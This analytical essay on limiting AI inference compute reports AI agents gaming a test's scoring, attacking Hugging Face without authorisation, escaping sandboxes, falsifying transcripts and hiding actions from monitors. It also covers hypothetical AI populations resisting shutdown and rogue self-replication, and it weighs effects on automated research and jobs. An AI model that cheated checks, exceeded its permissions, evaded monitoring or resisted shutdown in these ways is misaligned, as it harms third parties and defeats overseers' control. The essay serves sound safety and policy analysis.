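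Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find a way to keep people from switching off its servers, for example by recruiting people to rent property and servers on its behalf, or by faking evidence of normal work while using a company's machines for something else. A fairly small site safe from shutdown could hold a great many copies. On his account, the AI systems need large numbers to win a conflict, but they can secure a base with far fewer.

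He also thinks that a world with few AI systems could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single system could copy itself and face little competition for server space. Whether he is right depends on how the other systems would behave. A smaller population is safer if nearly all of them would join an attack, but if most would keep working for people, a serving limit would also remove many of the agents that could help defend against the attackers.

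In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a related danger called rogue replication, in which agents obtain a model's parameters, run them on computers that nobody supervises, and pay for more computers with money they earn or steal. The size of such a population depends on how much compute the agents can acquire for themselves, regardless of how much companies choose to deploy.

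### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on how a population of agents behaves comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by the intended method, and many of the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that a software service they all used also let them leave messages for one another.

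Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, later spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mostly looking for clues about how the test scored their work. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

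The incident supports the claim that copies share flaws. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. However, their decisions were not independent, because the agents were reading the same messages and had gathered on the board largely to find ways to cheat.

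They also coordinated quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents could often understand very terse messages, which METR suggests may be because copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, already shared much of the context.

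METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents ran experiments for the others to learn from, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. But the group never found a general way to fool the scoring system during the period METR studied. Much of its effort went into evading a check that OpenAI had not built. The agents had inferred the check from a paper about the test, and the mistake spread through the group. Shared flaws can therefore make a population less effective as well as more dangerous.

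People were slow to notice and understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI detected the unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the company did not yet grasp the wider implications. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

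One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can organise themselves and do real damage to a company, but much weaker evidence about how the danger grows with the number of agents. Nobody repeated the test with a tenth or a hundred times as many.

### Total numbers, teams and permissions

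The July population was much smaller than commercial fleets. At 20 agents per H100-equivalent, 1,200 agents need about 60 H100-equivalents, or 600 if the research model used ten times as much compute per agent. Even the lower end of Li and Bye's estimate for 2027 is more than 27,000 times the number of agents on the board. OpenAI could have run the same test under almost any serving limit that let it stay in business.

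Aguirre's per-system limit would not have applied either, even if all 1,200 agents were counted as one system. On the illustrative figures, they together use about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of rated capacity, far below both his ceiling and his reporting threshold.

Larger numbers could still raise the risk by giving a rare failure more chances to occur. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that when many agents search for a solution in parallel, with some randomness in each search, it becomes likelier that one of them will find an excellent answer. It also becomes likelier that one will exploit a loophole and break an important constraint. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of doing so, then

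P(at least one does) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The serving limit in the previous section's worked example cut capacity by 58%. A cut of that size would reduce a fleet of 10,000 agents to 4,200.

| Chance per agent | 10,000 agents | 4,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.42% |

Reducing the number of agents lowers the risk proportionally if the failure is very rare, but achieves almost nothing if the failure is common, because some agent will fail anyway. The conduct in July looks closer to the common case, at least for agents with impossible tasks and a shared service to exploit.

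The formula also assumes that agents fail independently, but they may not. If a flaw in the model affects every copy, ten copies may be enough to produce the failure, though more copies could then do more harm. When agents can communicate, they can all use what one of them discovers. In July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours hundreds were using it.

Other incidents suggest that permissions and persistence matter more than the number of agents. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation in which a model that could pursue a goal for a long time met a restriction on its environment. Earlier models would have stopped and reported back to the user, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A single agent can cause that kind of breach. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI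 Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents stored information and coordinated on an outside website without authorisation, which they could do because they had web access.

### Agents on stolen or unregistered hardware

A limit on legal serving would not stop agents from running on hardware that its owners do not declare or do not control. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a suite of 86 tasks, to test the skills agents would need to do this: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of its developer's systems, installing copies on other computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The five frontier models they tested succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly, but the researchers concluded that they did not then pose a credible threat of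 self-replication.

Those models date from early 2025 at the latest, so the conclusion is weak evidence about current ones. It is also uncertain how well tests of separate skills predict success in the whole operation. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success in each of the four areas would complete all four only 24% of the time. It might do better if it could retry, and worse against defenders who noticed its first attempt. The agents of July 2026 obtained working credentials and ran code on machines that belonged to others. Running a copy of a frontier model on such a machine is harder, because the parameters alone need a lot of memory.

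Running a large population of agents still takes only a modest amount of hardware by industrial standards. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, have a total of about 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The open model Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, and nobody would have to steal its parameters because anyone can download them. The remaining memory could hold the caches of roughly 170 agents with 128,000 tokens of context each, so four or five such clusters could run as many agents as joined the attack on Hugging Face.

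Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, warned in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK. The July attack falls far short of this forecast. Most hijacked computers could not run a frontier model, so the swarm would still need access to AI chips.

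Agents running without permission might use the developer's own chips. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's research on rogue deployments, in which agents run inside an AI company without its permission. It suggests that agents might take extra compute because training rewards models for solving problems, or appearing to solve them, by any means they can find. A serving limit that included internal deployment would cover these chips, but total usage figures would not show which agents had permission to run.

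A limit could affect rogue populations indirectly. If companies bought fewer chips because of it, there would be less hardware to steal, and renting it would cost more. If the limit instead left installed chips idle, an agent that broke into a data centre would find spare capacity, unless the owners had cut the power. Limiting the production of chips therefore does more against this threat than limiting their use.

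### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice imposed a much narrower limit on itself. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused inference with its frontier models in research clusters for some runs, including those that could execute code. The company says that securing its research environments has come at great cost and delayed its frontier research.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it off the internet. The emergency stop also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable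 models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers that separated them. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses they exposed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet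 access blocked.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by late October.

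Unlike a serving limit, this pause depended on what the models could do and which tools they could use, regardless of how much compute they consumed. It applied to the systems that had caused the trouble and let OpenAI run agents to test its defences, which a complete stop on inference would have prevented. But the company chose when to begin the pause, what to exempt and when the safeguards were good enough.

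### Alternatives to a general limit

A cap on agents per task would limit the size of each team but not the number of teams working. In July, OpenAI gave 1,200 agents separate tasks, and they formed a team themselves, so a cap that counted only the agents assigned to each task would have changed little. A cap on the number of agents that communicate would have applied, but OpenAI could have enforced it only after discovering the message board. Caps on team size therefore depend on isolating agents from those working on other tasks.

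Where isolation works, it limits coordination far more efficiently than cutting the total number of agents. 1,200 agents that can all reach one another form about 720,000 possible pairs. Halving the population leaves about 180,000 pairs, while dividing all 1,200 into sealed groups of ten leaves 5,400 and keeps every agent working. The number of pairs is only a rough indicator of danger, since one message board can connect everyone, but it shows how much work a general limit gives up for a modest reduction in contact.

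It is hard to keep groups of agents from communicating with each other. After agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which wiped the messages on it. According to METR's timeline, new runs started on the evening of 7 July, and agents were communicating through the service again within about 20 hours. Barring internet access closes many routes at once and suits training and testing, but it would cost much more in commercial use, where many agents need the web to do their jobs.

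Osogami would limit how long an agent may act on its own. In the simplest version of his proposal, an agent may take T steps in a row without a person's involvement only if experience shows that sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk. The attack on Hugging Face began more than three days after the first of the July agents started, so a one-day limit on each run would have stopped the early participants before the attack. Later agents could still have continued from the early agents' notes. The agent that created the main message board passed its findings to a newer one with a larger budget. A time limit would work much better if each run also started without access to what earlier runs left behind.

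OpenAI's expanded monitoring system samples what models produce during training and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which would be a great improvement on the eight days of July. According to the technology site tbreak, the system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. If that compute came out of a fixed fleet, the fleet could run about 17% fewer agents, a much smaller loss than the 58% cut in the worked example.

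Once the company decides to intervene, it can act faster still. OpenAI has installed an emergency stop that ends a chosen job within 35 seconds, according to CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian-language report. At 50 tokens per second, 1,200 agents would write about 2 million tokens in that time. The longer delay will probably come before the decision, while the monitors work out that something is wrong. The records they check may also be false. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained commands or results that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases it found were small tests.

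OpenAI's plan for preventing another such incident centers on containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response rather than a ceiling on the number of agents. That seems the right priority for incidents on the scale of July's, since a general limit low enough to prevent them would stop nearly all use of AI.

A general limit has an advantage over these measures because it doesn't require anyone to know which agents are dangerous. Isolation can fail, and an AI monitor may share the flaws of the agents it watches. If both failed, a cap on total compute would still limit the number of agents on legal hardware. That protection would be valuable if a takeover required tens of millions of cooperating agents, but nearly worthless if a few thousand were enough. Neither Karnofsky's argument nor the Hugging Face incident establishes where the threshold lies between those figures.

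## Judging the effect on automated AI research and on a race after an agreement fails

An AI agent that does AI research uses inference to propose experiments, write the programs that run them and interpret the results, just as a customer service agent uses it to answer customers. If agents did enough of this research, each generation of models could speed up the development of the next. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and an extremely fast version of it an intelligence explosion. A serving limit could slow the feedback by leaving fewer chips for research agents, or speed it up by shifting chips to them.

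### Limits that cover only customers

In the earlier example of a training-only cap, a fleet of 10 million H100-equivalents had 9.5 million available for inference. Suppose a government then limits service to customers to 4 million and exempts internal deployment, which leaves 5.5 million that the owners may not use for customers. Some might stand idle, but a developer could also use them to run its own models as researchers. At 20 agents per H100-equivalent, all 5.5 million could run 110 million agents. Such a limit could speed up AI research, because customers would otherwise have paid to use many of those chips.

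Research agents currently need far less hardware than that. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. On the illustrative figures, these agents would use 1,500 H100-equivalents, or 15,000 if each used ten times as much compute. A limit on all inference, including internal deployment, would therefore have to be very low to affect them. A developer short of compute would probably turn away free chatbot users before it switched off its research agents. To slow research, the rule would need a separate and much lower ceiling for internal use.

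Agents also have to test their ideas, often by training small models, and a serving limit doesn't cover the compute they use for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% went to experiments. A cap that applies only to training runs above a certain size wouldn't cover the smaller experiments either.

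### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3, where the AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction.

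Anthropic measured its own work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two weaknesses that the company acknowledges: the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work can introduce errors. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Progress might hardly speed up if Claude led a quarter of the tasks but every project still waited for a person to choose its direction or for chips to run its experiments.

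Other evidence supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. OpenAI cautions that adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result to look for. On that harder skill, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

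### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or in training compute. A training-only cap would create roughly the second of these conditions. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

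The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the economists set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the third quantity, the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the product of the three quantities exceeds 1 only if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

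For comparison, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported, in a survey, that it makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

This is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach 15% per point over the same period.

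The result is sensitive to the inputs, however. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. With that estimate, if research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster since coding agents arrived, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the feedback is still too small to sustain itself, and even weaker evidence that this will be true next year.

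Inference compute affects the second quantity. In one version of the model, the rise in research effort per point equals the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference would have to account for about half of research spending to reach the threshold. The factor comes from combining two older studies, and the economists found no public data on the share. Still, this reasoning provides the best argument for limiting internal inference. If better models and more inference are strong complements, a better model adds little to research when there are few chips to run it on.

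A cap on training compute alone might already do much to slow automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped most at the largest scales, with gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold for small models. If new algorithms need ever larger training runs, a ban on those runs would stall the feedback loop, and research agents would mostly accumulate ideas that nobody could use until the ban ended. But developers may have found such algorithms because they were building ever larger models. Under a cap, they would use agents to help look for methods that work at small scale.

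Acceleration could also come in spurts. AI might improve only the parts of development where a computer can check the result, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on the parts that AI doesn't speed up.

The speed of AI progress is an unreliable sign of whether improvements are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and below 1 the effect fades. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1. A government that waited for visible acceleration before limiting internal inference might therefore act too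 late.

### Requiring companies to serve customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, proposes almost the opposite of a serving limit. It would have the United States require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to inference for outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research whose results the companies publish, or to safety nonprofits, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because companies would have to leave idle any chips that customers didn't use.

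The proposal treats serving customers as the safer use of chips because it leaves fewer for training and studying new models, while companies keep their revenue. If all the serving in the example fleet was for customers, the rule would raise customer serving from 4 million to 7 million H100-equivalents and cut capability research from 6 million to 500,000. The fleet could then run 140 million agents for customers, up from 80 million. The proposal would therefore slow research but allow more agents to run, which people who fear large numbers of existing agents would see as a step backwards.

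Companies could evade the rule by having customers do their research. An outside firm might buy inference, use it to generate training data or practice runs for the next model, and sell the results back. A developer could also train on records of its customers' activity. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that inference sold as external was external, although harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough without audits. A company could also prepare for a full pause by generating and storing data beforehand, and human engineers could still make inference more efficient during the pause.

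The safety share has a different weakness, since a regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on making companies publish the research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best models and methods out of its safety research, making that research less useful. The plan therefore starts at about 5%, allows some code to stay secret, and moves towards 25% if this approach produces safety research. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute alone, so the proposed minimum is a much larger commitment than the two percentages suggest.

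In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the published research leaks enough to equal spending another 5% of compute on capabilities. Capability research on the example fleet would then effectively fall from 6 million to 1 million, a sixfold cut instead of a twelvefold one.

A fixed percentage also loosens as the fleet grows. After two years of 3.3-fold growth, 5% of the fleet would be 5.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the companies used for research before the rule. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that fixed shares produce most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a slowdown is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

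Its alternative is to restrict which models do the research. For example, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would matter a lot if progress were very fast, but little if progress were slow, since a nine-month-old model would then be almost as good as the newest. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims. Auditors would have to judge whether each use of a model counted as AI research, but not measure how much compute it took. For a government worried mainly about automated research, this seems better targeted than a ceiling on total inference.

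### Hardware growth and a failed agreement

An agreement that slows AI research may leave behind a growing compute reserve, meaning installed chips that their owners could switch to AI research if the agreement failed. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would build up a very large reserve, because it slows software improvements from about 2030 while hardware continues to grow. He compares the hardware to dry tinder that people stack around a fire they have only halted.

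His estimate starts from a figure that he attributes to the AI Futures Project, by which ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030, reaching about 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033. Each tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up, so the speed-up by then is 5², or 25. Compute grows at the same rate for one more year, then by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for six years, which together multiply it by roughly another 100. By 2040 there is about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030, and the speed-up is 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson gives as about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year on 2030 hardware would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

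The result depends most on the fivefold ratio, because the formula applies it again for every tenfold increase. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take with lower ratios.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | With 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4–5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |

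The ratio may well fall at the high end, because some research steps have to wait for others. For example, a training run has to finish before anyone can test the model. Ten thousand times as many chips allow many more experiments at once, but they can't shorten every step 600-fold. The 2033 figure depends less on the ratio holding and is easier to believe.

The growth rates matter less. Plan A's growth rates for 2034 to 2040 range from 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a final speed-up of about 240 to 1,600. If compute grew fourfold a year from 2030 to 2033, as under the plan's permit scheme, the speed-up in 2033 would be 18 instead of 25. A country that broke the agreement might have only its own chips to use. By Davidson's figures, the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute in 2040, down from 80% before the deal, so its own stock would have grown about 4,400-fold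 and its speed-up would be about 350.

The added risk also depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Davidson compares the intelligence explosion after a failed agreement with one that starts in 2030. If no explosion would have happened then, companies would have kept buying chips without any agreement, and much of the reserve would have existed anyway. But he also notes that the reserve could cause an explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. In that case, estimates of the risk rise most for people who think the default path is fairly safe, since a faster explosion can barely raise the estimate of someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99%.

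Under Plan A, algorithms build up along with hardware, because companies publish new ones and an international body bans those it considers too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could put all the banned algorithms into use almost at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try this, which would give each of them a reason to move first.

### Destroying the reserve

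The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other side. Each country would destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the agreement. In exchange for this risk, the world would get more compute for safety work and could run very large models that reason in readable text. Davidson concedes that this is a big advantage, because the alternative may be smaller models that reason in a form people can't read.

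He doubts that the threat would work. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, taking several days to detect the breach could be too slow, and the country that broke the agreement could copy its models elsewhere before it lost its data centres. With a third power such as Europe involved, it is unclear who could destroy whose chips.

Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would enforce the agreement by destroying the other side's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, so the same fear would discourage it from attacking. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, because the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out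 the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then cause them to destroy the same factories and data centres.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Plan A on LessWrong, questions whether the speed of an intelligence explosion is a major cause of risk. He expects the outcome to depend on how well people know how to align AI systems when the explosion starts, and an agreement lasting several years would add to that knowledge. He adds that an explosion would not automatically run at its maximum speed, since both people and AI systems would have some control over it.

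If the agreement held from 2030 to 2033 and then failed, safety researchers would have had three years plus about two weeks, compared with one year if the explosion had begun in 2030. McCluskey is clearly right if all time counts equally. But the extra years would come while AI was relatively weak, and the AI Futures Project itself holds that time is worth more late in an explosion, when researchers can study the dangerous systems directly. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems applies to much stronger ones. If most of it does, a failed agreement could still leave the world safer than no agreement. An agreement that failed in 2040 would have given researchers ten years, but almost no time to react at the end.

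Davidson would start with a ban on new compute and chip factories to stop hardware growth, and let AI improve slowly through software. If this proved riskier, governments could allow more chips later, whereas existing chips would be very hard to get rid of. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and he isn't sure which path is safer.

### When each rule lowers the risk

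While an agreement holds, a minimum share of compute for customers slows research more directly than a serving limit does. The minimum share takes compute away from research whatever the companies prefer, whereas a serving limit lets them cut other uses first. A serving limit would do better if nothing could stop outside customers from doing the research with inference they buy, which is the main way around a minimum share. A low enough limit on all inference would restrict those customers, but it would restrict everyone else just as much.

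Under either rule, companies would still have their existing chips if the agreement failed. With a split of 70%, 25% and 5%, a company could raise its capability research from 5% of its compute to 100% by dropping its customers and its safety work. By Davidson's ratio, that twentyfold increase would make research about eight times as fast. A company that had left the same chips idle under a serving limit could make the same switch without losing customers.

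A serving limit shrinks the reserve only if companies respond by buying fewer chips. Davidson's ratio implies that preventing one year of 3.3-fold hardware growth would make a later explosion about 2.3 times slower, and preventing three such years would make it 12 times slower. Companies that expected the limit to be temporary might keep buying chips. A minimum share for customers probably increases chip purchases, because the extra revenue helps pay for them.

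The AI Futures Project considers the reserve a smaller problem for a slowdown within the United States, which it expects to last a year or so before China catches up. An international agreement could last for decades, and a limit on making chips under such an agreement would address the reserve directly. Governments could combine this limit with a minimum share. If the example fleet stayed at 10 million H100-equivalents, the 5% left for capability research would stay at 500,000, and customers would still have 7 million.

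## Judging the effect on the speed of job automation

A firm usually replaces a worker with AI only if AI does the work more cheaply. A serving limit makes inference scarce, so operators can charge more for it, and some jobs that AI could do become too expensive to automate. Advocates hope this would give people time to find other work. The amount of time gained would depend on the price of inference relative to wages, and on how fast developers reduce the compute each task needs.

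### The cost of automating one task

Suppose that an insurance claim takes a person one hour, which costs the employer $40. AI can handle the same claim in ten agent-hours, because several agents attempt it and others check their work. At 20 agents per H100-equivalent, that takes half an H100-hour. A person then spends six minutes checking the result, which costs another $4. The firm saves money by automating if

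(compute per task × price of compute) + cost of checking < cost of the worker

When an H100-hour of inference sells for $4, the firm pays $2 for compute and $4 for checking per claim, which is $34 less than the $40 it would pay a worker. If a serving limit raised the price of an H100-hour to $100, AI would cost $54 per claim and the worker would keep the job. AI and the worker cost the same when an H100-hour sells for $72, 18 times the original price.

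The table applies the same two prices to other invented jobs. In every case, checking takes a tenth of the worker's time. The last column shows how long the higher price would protect each job if that price stayed at $100 and compute per task fell by two-thirds each year.

| Job | Cost of an hour of human work | H100-hours to replace it | Cost of AI at $4 | Cost of AI at $100 | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
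| Customer support | $25 | 0.05 | $2.70 | $7.50 | none |
| Contract review | $150 | 0.5 | $17 | $65 | none |
| Insurance claims | $40 | 0.5 | $6 | $54 | under 4 months |
| Difficult engineering | $100 | 10 | $50 | $1,010 | about 2 years |

The limit protects work that takes a lot of compute for each dollar of wages. The contract reviewer loses the job despite the limit because an hour of their work costs far more than an hour of the claims handler's, but AI needs no more compute to replace it. If compute per task fell 13-fold a year, as fast as the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen, the limit would protect the claims handler's job for about seven weeks and the engineer's for 11 months. A fixed cap might protect them for somewhat longer, since an H100-hour can become more valuable as it does more work. But AI could also do more work under the cap each year, so the price of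 handling a claim would still fall.

A moderate limit would probably not raise the price anywhere near 18-fold. The increase depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, then

price with the limit ÷ price without it = (capacity without the limit ÷ capacity with it)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

In the earlier worked example, the limit cut serving capacity by 58%, from 9.5 million to 4 million H100-equivalents. With an elasticity of 1, the price would rise from $4 to $9.50, and handling a claim with AI would cost $8.75. With an elasticity of 0.5, handling a claim would cost about $15. The worker would keep the job only if the elasticity were about 0.3 or lower. Use of AI has grown very quickly as prices have fallen, which suggests a higher elasticity, though better models explain part of that growth.

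The users who gain least from each H100-hour, such as people using a free chatbot, would drop out first. A firm that saves $34 on every claim would keep buying. A 58% cut could therefore eliminate much AI use and still protect few jobs.

### Wages and the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this process leads if compute can eventually do every kind of work. He assumes that developers find a way to do each task with some finite amount of compute, that the total supply of compute grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Nobody then pays a worker more than it would cost to do the same work with compute:

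long-run wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to do the work

If an H100-hour costs $4, an hour of the claims handler's work would be worth at most $2, leaving out the cost of checking. But this maximum depends heavily on how much compute the work takes. Restrepo cites a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the human brain. If replacing a person took 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about ten H100s, the maximum would be $40 an hour.

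In his model, AI eventually takes part in all the work that must expand for the economy to grow, such as producing energy and delivering goods. People may keep doing other work, such as hospitality or live performance, though the same ceiling applies to their pay. Workers' share of total income falls towards zero, but their total wages still end up higher than before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

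Restrepo compares two routes to that outcome. If compute is scarce, firms automate a worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by know-how, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can drop suddenly. He doesn't model a cap on compute, but a cap on deployment compute would push the economy towards the smoother route.

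A cap on training alone would prevent many of the sudden drops, because models would gain few new abilities. Adding the serving limit would slow only the spread of abilities that AI already has.

The model also gives a reason to oppose limits. Restrepo proves that if AI's abilities stay fixed, workers' total pay never falls when compute increases and may rise, because more compute in automated tasks makes the remaining human work more valuable. A serving limit would therefore support the pay of people whose tasks AI is taking over, but could hold down workers' total pay. Restrepo suggests distributing the gains through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns.

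A limit that kept wages up would also give firms more reason to automate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that rising wages can eventually make machines profitable even if the machines never improve. They expect governments to struggle to steer technology permanently so that the economy keeps growing while workers keep a substantial share of income.

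### Workers who cannot borrow

In Restrepo's model, workers move freely between the tasks their skills allow. In practice, people who lose their jobs may spend months unemployed or retraining, and *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that these delays can justify slower automation.

In their model, a displaced worker's income falls at first and partly recovers after the worker moves to another occupation. The worker can't borrow enough to cover the gap, so an extra dollar in the early years is worth more to the worker than to the firm, which can wait for its profits. The firm ignores this difference when it decides how much to automate, so it automates too much. Slowing automation gives displaced workers more income in those early years.

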